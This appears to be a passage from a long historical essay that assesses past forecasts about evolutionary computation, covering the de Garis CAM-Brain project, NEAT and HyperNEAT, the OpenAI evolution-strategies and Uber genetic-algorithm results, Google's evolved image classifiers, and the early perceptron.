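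The estimate helps defend artificial evolution because it supports the claim that past experiments were far too small to settle the matter. But it also means that faster hardware alone would not have made them large enough within a researcher's lifetime. Nearly all of the improvement would have to come from better selection methods, which nobody could forecast from Moore's law. Yampolskiy, who quotes the same estimate, gives the same explanation for the lack of complex artificial life as for the lack of evolved software.

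A more useful test is to enlarge a system and measure what changes. Channon later did this with Geb, in runs some of which lasted years. Raising only the population limit, or only the limit on each agent's neurons, eventually stopped helping. When Channon raised both together, the complexity of the most complex agent kept increasing, but only with the logarithm of the system's size. Each doubling added the same amount, so a system 1,000 times larger would gain only about ten times that amount. Such scaling curves are rare in evolutionary computation, and this one gives little reason to expect great complexity from more hardware alone.

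### Richer environments and pretrained judges

By 2021, some of the field's leading researchers were looking to the environment instead. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop where Kenneth Stanley, then at OpenAI, described evolving mazes together with agents that solve them. A maze could reproduce only if an agent solved it, and an agent could reproduce only if it solved a maze. Both became more complex and varied. But Stanley conceded that the mazes would always be mazes, and he saw the environments people can simulate as a major limitation.

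The roboticist Rodney Brooks also spoke there. He had once given evolutionary computation a 50% chance of coming to dominate AI, but explained that he had meant only that AI needed evolution or some other revolutionary approach.

Since 2024, researchers have tried using large pretrained models (foundation models) to recognize interesting results. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes an earlier case where open-ended evolution depended on people choosing what to keep. Its method replaces the people with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The search adjusts a simulation's rules, and CLIP compares the resulting images with a written description or with one another. Comparing the images with one another lets the search favor simulations that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones.

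The 2025 paper on vision-language models runs its simulations in Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life in which patterns can glide and change shape. Gemma-3, a model that handles both images and text, proposes what the simulation should produce next, and the search looks for rules that produce it. The paper reports interesting open-ended behavior both with a single target and with a sequence of targets.

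These experiments don't measure the same thing as activity statistics. A high score means that a pretrained network rates the images as new or as matching a description, whether or not anything in the simulation has become better at surviving. The experiments also have no neutral shadow, and the sequence of images is finite. The approach may well find patterns that people would have missed, but it again relies on an outside judge, which Ray had tried to remove. The judge is now a network trained by gradient descent.

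## Neuroevolution before deep learning

Neural networks trained by gradient descent eventually dominated AI, so the most direct test of evolution as a rival was to evolve neural networks. Two programmes did this in opposite ways. Hugo de Garis, at the ATR laboratory near Kyoto, began with a target size of a billion artificial neurons for his artificial brain and looked for hardware that could support it. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, at the University of Texas at Austin, began with the smallest possible networks and let them grow only when growth helped.

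### A billion neurons by 2001

De Garis had earlier evolved small networks, or modules, to control a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy. One module made it walk straight, and others made it turn, peck at food or mate. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, De Garis (1996) recalls that virtually every network he tried to evolve "evolved successfully". But each new module slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, so he thought speed was the main obstacle. He expected that special hardware would let him evolve tens of thousands of modules and join them into an artificial brain.

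He first stated the goal in 1993, with a deadline of 2001. He argued that nobody would need to understand the finished brain, because evolution can improve a system of any complexity as long as its score keeps rising. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the score will keep rising, which is the hard part. In later experiments with Avida, the hardest function never evolved when simpler ones earned no reward.

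The money came partly from the Japanese state. Government, industry and universities had set up ATR in 1986 as a company to do basic research. It depended on investment from the Japan Key Technology Center, which could cover up to 70% of research funding, usually for no more than seven years. According to ATR's *A Company Founded to Pursue Basic Research*, the center drew on dividends from the government's shares in NTT, the telephone company. These investments ended in 2001, the year of de Garis's deadline.

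The forecast did not change for several years. In a web text that Eugene Leitl reposted in January 1997, de Garis wrote that his group had already put together about 10 million neurons and was confident of reaching a billion by 2001. He added, "The numbers are no longer the issue." In a seminar abstract from the same year, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he also expected to meet the target on time.

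By December 1998, the projection for the coming year was at most 40 million neurons. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, still called a billion "reachable if we really want". A later version of the design had room for about 75 million.

### What the brain machine did

The networks grew inside a cellular automaton, and de Garis wrote the rules for its cells by hand. The flat version took 11,000 of them and the three-dimensional version more than 60,000, which was far too many to build into a chip. His group therefore switched to a much simpler model in which every signal is a 0 or a 1. The CAM-Brain Machine evolved a module in this model as follows:

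1. A string of about 91,000 bits places neurons in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells and gives every cell its growth instructions.
2. The neurons send out branching trails, which grow through the cube and connect where they meet.
3. The machine feeds signals into the finished network and scores how closely its output matches a target.
4. It recombines and mutates the best strings, and repeats the process for hundreds of generations.

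An earlier machine from MIT needed up to 69 minutes to evolve one module. The new one, which used 72 reprogrammable chips, was supposed to need about a second. It was an engineering advance, and it removed the obstacle de Garis had identified.

While they waited for the machine, de Garis and colleagues evolved a set of modest modules in software. One computed exclusive-or, which outputs a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations. Another produced 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros, and a third fired more often for a moving line than for random dots. The researchers were surprised that strings of some 90,000 bits evolved so quickly, and suggested that each task might have a great many solutions. If so, the speed was due more to the ease of the tasks than to how well evolution handles long strings.

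In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) describe a harder case, in which a module had to reproduce an arbitrary curve. The module followed the curve fairly well for a limited time. They proposed getting longer behaviors by having many modules take turns.

People still had to decide what each module should do, write its fitness function and wire the modules together. De Garis and Korkin allowed 30 minutes of human work per module, or 32,000 hours for 64,000 modules, which is about 16 years for one full-time engineer. The special hardware could evolve all of them in 18 hours, at one second each, so the human work had become the bottleneck.

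### How the project ended

The brain was meant to control a robot kitten with 23 motors. De Garis and colleagues wrote that they chose a kitten partly because media attention would make funding after 2001 more likely. Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, paraphrased de Garis as telling a US government laboratory in January 1999 that the kitten should be running about "within a couple of years". In the 2001 article, the kitten was still about two years away.

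Research use of the machine began in December 1999. In an email two months later (2000), de Garis said he had no experience yet of combining many modules. He had by then moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which agreed to buy a machine for $500,000. His group ran some of the first experiments on the actual hardware there. In *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, de Garis, De Penning and colleagues (2001) still treated the quality of single modules as something to establish before anyone could build a brain from them.

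De Garis described what followed in a message that the writer Damien Broderick (2002) posted as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The machine repeatedly cut the power in Starlab's old building. It worked after a move, but Starlab had not paid its builder in full, and the builder switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen it run for about a month. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. He blamed both the builder and Starlab's chief executive, so this is one side of a dispute. By 2002 he was working on quantum algorithms and predicted that they would largely kill off evolutionary computation.

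### NEAT and the problem of crossing networks

Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NEAT, addressed a problem that had led some researchers to give up crossover for networks. Two networks may solve a task with the same three hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) but list them in different orders, as A, B, C and C, B, A. A child that takes the last two units from the first parent and the first from the second gets C, B, C and has lost A. A set of *n* hidden units can be listed in *n*! orders, and the problem gets worse when the parents also have different structures.

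In NEAT, each connection has its own gene. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, number new genes in order across the whole population. Offspring inherit this number, called a historical marking, along with the gene. Two genes with the same number descend from the same mutation, so crossover can line them up without analyzing the networks.

Two parent networks each have inputs *a*, *b* and *c* and a hidden unit *h*. An ancestor of both gained *h* when a mutation split the connection from *b* to the output, switching off gene 2 and creating genes 4 and 5. Later the first parent gained gene 6 and the second gained gene 7. The first parent has the higher score.

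| Gene | Connection | First parent | Second parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* → output | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | *b* → output | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 (off) |
| 3 | *c* → output | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | *b* → *h* | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | *h* → output | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | *a* → *h* | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| 7 | *c* → *h* | – | −0.4 | – |

For genes 1 to 5, the child takes each weight from a randomly chosen parent. Genes without a match come from the fitter parent, so the child gets gene 6 but not gene 7. If the parents had been equally fit, the child could have inherited both, and *h* would have combined all three inputs.

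The markings also show how closely two networks are related. For small networks, the distance is the number of unmatched genes plus 0.4 times the average difference between matching weights. In this example, the distance is 2 + 0.4 × 0.42, or about 2.2. Stanley and Miikkulainen usually put networks in the same species if the distance was below 3.

Species matter because a new unit usually lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted its weights. NEAT divides each network's score by the size of its species. In a population of thirty similar networks that score 90 each and two unusual ones that score 60 each, the thirty count for 90 in total and the two count for 60. The pair gets 40% of the next generation's places, although it makes up 6% of the population. This gives new structures time to improve, which lets NEAT start every run with no hidden units.

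### Balancing two poles

The main test was to balance two poles, one ten times as long as the other, hinged to a simulated cart on a short track. The network sets the force on the cart fifty times a second, and it succeeds if both poles stay up for about 30 minutes of simulated time. In the harder version, the network is not given the velocities and has to infer them from changes in position. The figures for the rival methods come from earlier publications.

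| Method | Evaluations, with velocities | Evaluations, without velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | 307,200 | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 80,000 | – |
| SANE | 12,600 | – |
| Cellular Encoding | – | 840,000 |
| ESP | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

SANE and ESP evolve separate neurons and combine them into networks of a fixed shape. NEAT's lead over ESP on the easier version was not statistically significant. On the harder version, NEAT was five times faster, mainly because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution. Apart from the restarts, the two ran at similar speeds.

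Stanley and Miikkulainen also tested NEAT on the easier version with one part removed at a time, a more careful test than most evolutionary methods of the time received. With ten fixed hidden units and no growth, it failed in 80% of runs. Starting from random structures made it more than six times slower. Without crossover it needed 5,557 evaluations instead of 3,600, so crossover helped much less than starting small did.

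The weakness was in the benchmark, which tiny networks can solve. NEAT's solutions to the easier version had between zero and four hidden units. *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution* (2020) notes that, under some conditions, a network with no hidden units can solve the benchmark, which means roughly one weight for each of the six inputs. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) lists the benchmark's low computing requirements among the reasons it became popular.

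Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen reported in 2008 that choosing all the weights at random solved the single-pole balancing task in 199 evaluations on average, while NEAT took 743. When they withheld the velocities, random guessing took 8,557 evaluations and NEAT took 1,523, so evolution became more useful as the task got harder.

The same comparison included methods that used backpropagation. One, a form of Q-learning, which estimates how good each possible action is, took 2,056 evaluations on the easier task and 11,331 on the harder one. A ranking of training methods based on pole balancing would therefore have put evolution ahead of backpropagation. In pole balancing, nobody tells the network the right push at each moment, so backpropagation had to work from an estimated error, whereas a network learning to label images gets the correct answer with every example. The pole-balancing networks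 also had so few weights that evolution lost little by ignoring derivatives.

### Size, and what HyperNEAT was meant to fix

Stanley (2004), in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, warned that even if a network could solve a hard task, evolution might fail to find it among so many possible weights. UT Austin's *NEAT* project page described networks of "unbounded complexity". NEAT sets no upper limit on size, but its networks grow slowly. At the settings for the easier pole-balancing task, each offspring had a 5% chance of gaining a connection and a 3% chance of gaining a unit, which adds one more active connection. A line of descent would therefore gain about one connection every 12 generations and need some 12 million generations to gain a million. Researchers could raise these rates, but evolution would then have to adjust many untested weights at once.

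Starting with a small network doesn't help much with images either. If the images are 28 × 28 pixels and there are ten possible labels, the smallest network that connects every input to every output already has 7,840 weights.

HyperNEAT, which Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci described in 2009, was meant to separate the size of the network from the size of the search. It uses an indirect encoding, in which NEAT evolves a small network that takes the positions of two units in the large network and outputs the weight between them. For example, if the small network computed 1 minus the distance between the units, it would set nine weights, each 1, 0 or −1, between three inputs and three outputs at positions 0, 1 and 2. The same rule could set all 9,150,625 weights between two grids of 55 × 55 units. A pattern that is useful in one part of an image then appears everywhere, so evolution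 doesn't have to discover it thousands of times.

The drawback is that the large network can contain only patterns that the small one can express. In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen rejected indirect encoding for NEAT partly because it can bias the search in unpredictable ways. Cellular Encoding, the slowest method on the harder pole-balancing task, was an indirect encoding.

*Data-efficient Neuroevolution with Kernel-Based Surrogate Models* (2018) calls NEAT the standard method for neuroevolution and mentions uses from video games to particle physics. But on the standard control tasks, networks stayed very small when evolution set each weight individually. A pole balancer with four hidden units has about 40 weights if every input, including a constant one, connects to every hidden and output unit. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, using backpropagation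 to adjust each of its roughly 12 million weights separately, about 300,000 times as many. HyperNEAT's networks could also have millions of connections, but a far smaller number of evolved values determined them.

### Which programme was the better guide

Stanley and Miikkulainen provided much better evidence about NEAT. They reported repeated runs, failure rates and comparisons with rivals, and showed which parts of the method mattered. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that NEAT would keep doing well on control problems with a few inputs. The results gave no basis for a forecast about large networks, because the experiments varied the difficulty of the task but not the number of weights it required. Giving the pole balancer 60 or 600 mostly irrelevant inputs instead of six would have been an easy way to start measuring how NEAT performed as networks grew.

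The Kyoto project publicly forecast the size it would reach, with a number and a date, so the forecast could be proved wrong. The bankruptcy makes the failure harder to interpret, since the machine had little time to run. But the target had already fallen by a factor of 25 in December 1998, well before the money trouble at Starlab. The neuron count was also a poor measure of progress, because it showed only how many simulated neurons would fit in the machine's memory, which was bound to rise as memory got cheaper. The number of evolved modules that had worked together would have been a much better measure, and de Garis had not yet tried to combine many of them when the machine started running.

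## The revival of neuroevolution from 2017 to 2019

By the mid-2010s, deep learning, the training of many-layered networks by backpropagation, had produced the best systems for recognizing images and speech. Few researchers still expected evolution to compete. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) recall a common belief that evolution worked poorly on networks with more than about 10,000 weights. Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI, Uber and Google published results on evolving networks with a million weights or more, and several prominent researchers predicted that evolution would be the next method to succeed.

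### Forecasts of a second breakthrough

Sipper and colleagues wrote in 2017 that evolutionary computation was poised to be "The Next Big Thing" in AI and that people would soon use it far more. They argued, among other reasons, that evolution can work without a gradient, needs little or no data, runs easily in parallel and can design things from scratch. They added that since natural selection had produced human intelligence, artificial intelligence would surely benefit from it too.

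Kenneth Stanley, co-inventor of NEAT, made the same appeal to nature in *Neuroevolution*, an O'Reilly essay that begins by announcing the field's comeback. He called neuroevolution the only branch of AI with "an actual proof of concept", since brains did evolve. Their evolution proves that the method can work, but not how much computation it needs. Stanley knew that NEAT's networks grow far too slowly to approach the 100 trillion connections of a human brain.

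Risto Miikkulainen, the other inventor of NEAT, made the strongest claims. In a 2018 article for VentureBeat, he suggested viewing evolution as "the next step in the progress of AI". In *Evolution is the New Deep Learning*, published online at about the same time, Hodjat, Miikkulainen and colleagues wrote that evolutionary computation was "on the verge of a similar breakthrough" to deep learning's. They argued that the basic ideas of neural networks had existed for decades before there was enough data and computing to make them powerful, and that the basic ideas of evolution, which were just as old, stood to gain in a similar way.

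That argument would apply to almost any old method that can use a bigger computer. Their best evidence for evolution in particular was the new work from the large laboratories.

### OpenAI's evolution strategy

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. Both are reinforcement learning tasks, in which a program learns from rewards, such as points, instead of from correct answers. Their version of ES keeps one central list of weights and repeats three steps:

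1. Make many copies of the list and add random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Let each copy play and record its total score.
3. Move the central list toward the noise that scored well, in proportion to the scores.

They tested the noise in mirrored pairs, adding it to one copy and subtracting it from the other. They also replaced the scores with ranks so that one lucky game couldn't dominate a step.

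The main innovation was a way to reduce communication between computers. When many computers train one network by backpropagation, they usually have to exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight. With ES, the computers can agree on their random seeds in advance, so each can regenerate the others' noise and needs to send only its score.

On Atari, Salimans and colleagues compared ES with A3C, a policy gradient method. Policy gradient methods try random actions and use backpropagation to make the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. With about the same amount of network computation, ES scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. On some games the scores differed greatly. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo to A3C's 106, but 9.5 on Breakout to A3C's 551.6. ES needed about three times as many frames of play, but it took about an hour on 720 processors, while A3C took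 a day.

The hardest robot task was making a simulated humanoid walk. ES took about 11 hours on a machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440, so 80 times as many cores made it about 66 times as fast.

This is a real scaling curve, but it measures how soon ES reaches a fixed score, not how much higher the score would go with more compute or how much compute a harder task would need. Speed was also the strength of Koza's 1,000-processor machine. A forecaster who saw "scalable" in the title needed to ask which kind of scaling the word referred to.

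The humanoid was also a weaker test of large networks than it seemed. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) solved it with no hidden units. Their controller only computed weighted sums of normalized sensor readings, yet it earned the highest humanoid reward reported until then. Half of their 100 runs reached the ES study's target score within 21 minutes on 48 processors. They concluded that their method used at least 15 times less computation than ES, although counting the slower half of their runs would reduce that advantage.

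Their method also tries random perturbations of a central point and moves the point according to their scores, and they describe ES as a more complicated version of an algorithm at least 50 years old. The result therefore supports this kind of search on robot control, but it undermines the inference from ES's success on the humanoid that it could train large networks.

### The cost of a gradient made from scores

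Salimans and colleagues acknowledged that ES resembles finite differences, the textbook method of estimating a gradient by changing the inputs slightly and watching the output. This suggests that it will scale poorly as the number of weights grows. A short calculation shows how poorly. The ES estimate of the gradient is:

*g* = (1 / (*N*σ)) × Σ *F*(θ + σ*ε*ᵢ) *ε*ᵢ

- θ is the central list of *d* weights, and *F* is the score.
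- *ε*ᵢ is the *i*th of *N* lists of random noise, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- σ sets the size of the noise.

Suppose *F* is linear, so that the true gradient is the same everywhere, and choose units in which that gradient has length 1. Also subtract *F*(θ) from every score, which leaves the average estimate unchanged and removes a source of noise. The rest takes four steps:

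1. Let *z*ᵢ be the part of *ε*ᵢ that points along the true gradient. The perturbation changes the score by σ*z*ᵢ, so *g* is the average of *z*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ.
2. Along the true gradient, *g* is the average of *z*ᵢ², which is about 1.
3. In each of the other *d* − 1 directions, *g* is an average of *N* products of unrelated random numbers. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/*N*. Added over all these directions, the squared error is about *d*/*N*.
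4. The cosine of the angle between *g* and the true gradient is the useful part divided by the total length, or 1/√(1 + *d*/*N*). This equals √(*N*/(*N* + *d*)).

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. For a network with a million weights and 1,440 perturbations, the cosine is √(1,440/1,001,440), or about 0.04, so almost all of the step is at right angles to the gradient.

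Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so computing an exact gradient takes about as much work as three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). ES uses 1,440 forward passes per step and gets about 4% of the improvement that a step of the same length along the exact gradient would give.

Sideways movement has no effect on a linear function, but it can increase the error on a curved one. If the error is shaped like a round bowl, a step of the best possible length removes a share of the error equal to the square of the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient, which here is about 0.14%. ES would need about 700 steps, or a million evaluations, to reduce the error by 63%, while one exact gradient step of the right length would reach the bottom.

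That total stays near *d* evaluations until the population size *N* becomes comparable to *d*, because doubling *N* nearly doubles the progress per step but also doubles the evaluations per step. This explains why ES can use a thousand processors efficiently and still need a great deal of computation. In 1971, Rechenberg had found the same dependence on the number of variables.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect on a network with 3,274,634 weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. At every step, they computed the exact gradient alongside the ES estimate. The correlation between the two averaged 3.9% with 10,000 perturbations, and they needed about 274,000 to reach 20%. The formula gives these percentages if the perturbations came in mirrored pairs, as in OpenAI's method, because each pair explores only one independent direction.

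(The population in OpenAI's own experiments is uncertain. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give 1,440 as the maximum, while Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's released code used 10,000. For a million weights, 10,000 independent perturbations would raise the cosine to about 0.1.)

The network still learned surprisingly well, reaching 97.0% accuracy after 2,000 ES updates, compared with 98.7% for backpropagation after the same number. But each ES update used 10,000 forward passes, while each backpropagation update used the equivalent of about three. Zhang and colleagues estimated that ES would roughly match backpropagation at a correlation of 20%, which would take 274,000 forward passes per update. They thought ES was unlikely ever to be a natural choice when exact gradients are available.

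### Why ES could still compete

Exact gradients usually aren't available in reinforcement learning tasks such as Atari and pole balancing, so policy gradient methods also have to estimate them from random trials. Salimans and colleagues argue that the noise in a simple policy gradient estimate grows with the number of actions in a game, while the noise in the ES estimate does not. ES should therefore do relatively well when games are long and actions have delayed effects.

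The cosine can also make ES look worse than it is, because it counts movement in directions that don't affect the score. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. The model has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and ES behaves exactly the same once the noise and step size are halved. They also got slightly better Atari results from the larger of two networks. The difficulty for ES depends on how many directions affect the score, which nobody could tell from the size of the network.

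ES had competed with backpropagation by approximating the gradient that backpropagation computes. In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) prove that the ES estimate of the gradient becomes nearly equivalent to a finite-difference estimate as the number of weights grows. With more weights, the length of a random perturbation varies less relative to its average, so dividing by that length, as their version of finite differences does, barely changes the direction of the estimate. They doubt that ES was as great an advance as it had seemed. The Atari scores are real, but the proof makes them poor evidence for populations, crossover or the other ideas that distinguish evolution from gradient descent.

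### Uber's genetic algorithm

A group at Uber AI Labs that included Stanley tested a genetic algorithm, which doesn't estimate a gradient. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a population of about 1,000 networks. In each generation, the algorithm made new networks by copying the best ones and adding random noise to the copies' weights. It kept the single best network unchanged and used no crossover.

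Each network had more than four million weights, and the group believed these were the largest networks anyone had evolved with a simple genetic algorithm. Instead of storing the weights, the program recorded only the random seed for the starting network and one for each later mutation. It could then rebuild a network from a few thousand bytes, a compression of about 10,000-fold.

The group ran tests on 13 Atari games. It chose nine because ES had done especially well or badly on them, and took the other four in alphabetical order. These are the scores on six of the games. DQN combines Q-learning with a deep network, and the random search generated random networks and kept the best.

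| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and the other three trained methods each had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. However, DQN learned from a fifth as many frames, and the group compared its simple genetic algorithm with the original DQN, not with the improved versions that already existed.

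The random-search results are the most informative. Random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. In less than an hour, it found a network that could build an igloo in Frostbite, enter it for a large reward and then repeat this on a harder level. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection helped. But without the random-search baseline, a win over DQN on Frostbite would have looked like much stronger evidence for evolution. Such and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this baseline themselves, whereas researchers studying the Royal Road functions found the embarrassing baseline only after the first results had looked like a success.

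They also measured the effect of more computing and found that six times as many frames improved the score on every game. Kangaroo rose from 3,790 to 11,254, but Seaquest rose only from 798 to 850, far below DQN's 5,861. The longer runs beat DQN on seven of the 13 games and, by the group's estimate, used slightly more computation. Two points per game are too few for a scaling curve, but they show that the returns varied greatly between games.

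On the humanoid task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES and performed slightly worse. Such and colleagues found this surprising, because genetic algorithms had previously done well on robot walking.

Such and colleagues made their best case for evolution's older ideas with a maze in which moving closer to the goal leads into a trap. A genetic algorithm using novelty search, which rewards new behavior instead of progress, reached the goal, while ES, DQN, a policy gradient method and the ordinary genetic algorithm all failed. This shows that exploration mattered in this maze, but they did not add similar exploration techniques to the gradient-based methods.

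### Evolving the design and training the weights

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) at Google instead used evolution to choose a network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them, and trained the weights with backpropagation. They tested this approach on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten categories.

The population usually contained 1,000 networks. Every run started from single-layer networks without convolutions, the operations that make networks good at images. A computer repeatedly picked two networks, deleted the less accurate one, and added a mutated copy of the other. Mutations could insert a layer, remove a layer or change a layer's settings. Each copy inherited the trained weights that still fit, then trained further.

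| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Random search | 87.3% |
| Evolution without inherited weights | 92.2% |
| ResNet, designed by people | 93.4% |
| Evolution, average of five runs | 94.1% |
| Evolution, best run | 94.6% |
| DenseNet, designed by people | 96.7% |

An average evolutionary run used about 9 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The random search ran for as long on the same hardware but performed only 2 × 10¹⁷ counted operations, because it kept producing small, poor networks and spent most of its time setting them up. The comparison therefore matched running time but not the amount of training. Three methods of crossover (combining parents) brought no improvement, so this was another modern system that worked without it.

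The next year, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared evolution with its main rival, reinforcement learning, under matched conditions. Both methods searched a narrower set of designs that other researchers had created for reinforcement learning. People fixed the overall layout, and the search filled in two small modules that the network repeated many times. The new evolutionary algorithm always deleted the oldest network instead of the worst, so an architecture survived only if its descendants also trained well. This guarded against lucky results.

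Each experiment trained 20,000 small networks on 450 graphics processors for about seven days. Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search each had five runs. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the two reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution's final networks also needed less computation to run than those from reinforcement learning.

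The winning design, AmoebaNet-A, set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much harder image test with 1,000 categories. The best human-designed network in the comparison scored 81.5%. But a version of AmoebaNet-A about the same size as the earlier design from reinforcement learning scored 82.8%, compared with 82.7% for that design. The score rose to 83.9% when the researchers enlarged the network from 87 million weights to 469 million and trained it by backpropagation. The record therefore owed more to scaling up gradient descent than to choosing evolution over reinforcement learning.

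Better baselines soon raised doubts about architecture search as a whole. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search with early stopping, which abandons unpromising networks before they finish training, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on two standard benchmarks. A random search that shared weights between candidates did better still. These results suggested that much of a method's success could come from the set of designs that people allowed it to search. They were not direct evidence against evolution, because ENAS uses reinforcement learning, and Google's evolved networks had beaten random search.

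### Sentient and Uber AI Labs

Miikkulainen had a commercial interest in his forecast, since he was vice president of research at Sentient Technologies, a San Francisco company that sold evolutionary AI. In 2014, Sentient announced a $103.5 million funding round, which brought its total to about $143 million. One of its products, Sentient Ascend, evolved web page designs to increase the share of visitors who bought something or signed up. Hodjat and colleagues presented Ascend as proof that evolution could routinely find new solutions in business. The company also used evolution to develop trading strategies for a hedge fund.

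The hedge fund closed in 2018 and Sentient dissolved in 2019. Another company, Evolv, took over Ascend, while Hodjat, Miikkulainen and several colleagues moved to Cognizant, an information technology company. Evolving web pages was useful enough for the product to outlast Sentient, but it was weak evidence about whether evolution could lead to general AI, because choosing among headlines, colors and layouts is a much smaller problem than setting millions of weights.

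Uber closed AI Labs in May 2020, during mass layoffs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The reason was probably financial, and the laboratory worked on much besides evolution, so the closure is weak evidence about how well the method works. But it broke up one of the few groups with the money and computers to test evolution on large networks.

### The forecasts as of 2024

Sipper and colleagues were wrong about the next big thing, which by 2024 was clearly the large language model, trained by gradient descent. Their more modest prediction, that people would use evolution more, fared better. Sarkar and colleagues list later uses that include meta-learning, in which a program improves how another program learns, and tuning the settings of other learning algorithms. These uses were mostly secondary, and the field still trained its main networks by backpropagation.

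Stanley's essay was accurate about the comeback, since three major laboratories took neuroevolution seriously. But the challenge to gradient descent did not last, even at OpenAI, which used a policy gradient method for the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019.

Miikkulainen's forecast of a breakthrough like deep learning's had failed by 2024. Martinez, Del Ser and colleagues had already given the main reason in *Lights and Shadows in Evolutionary Deep Learning* (2020). Most researchers agreed that training weights by evolution took too much time and computing to justify any gains, so gradient methods remained dominant. Miikkulainen had also written that deep learning modeled what people already knew, while evolution could create what did not yet exist. That contrast was hard to defend by 2024, when networks trained by gradient descent were writing programs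 and producing new images on request.

He had stronger evidence for architecture search, where evolved architectures had outperformed human-designed ones on an important benchmark. But the leading language models of 2024 used variants of the transformer, which people designed in 2017.

A careful reader could have made a better forecast at the end of 2017, after Zhang and colleagues had measured how much computation ES needed on a large network. That reader would have expected ES to remain useful where gradients were unavailable and processors were plentiful, but not to replace backpropagation for training large networks from scratch. This forecast held through 2024. It was less secure for networks that had already learned a great deal, because the number of directions that matter in them could be far smaller than the number of weights. Later experiments with pretrained language models reopened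 the question of whether ES could replace backpropagation for training such networks further.

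## Neural networks before and after they scaled

Hodjat, Miikkulainen and colleagues expected evolutionary computation to repeat the history of neural networks. For decades, neural networks looked no more promising than evolutionary computation. Most AI researchers had given up on neural networks by about 1970, and most did so again by about 2000, both times with some good reasons.

### The perceptron and its publicity

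In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) announced its support for the perceptron, a learning machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) had promised a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Popular Science's *From the archives* attributes a similar claim about conscious machines to Rosenblatt. He later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

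The demonstration was much more modest. Olazaran (1991) recounts in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. It grouped images by how much they overlapped rather than by recognizing squares, so it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared at random positions.

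A simple perceptron has a layer of detectors with fixed connections to the image. An output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only these weights. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that if some setting of the weights classifies all the training examples without error, the learning rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

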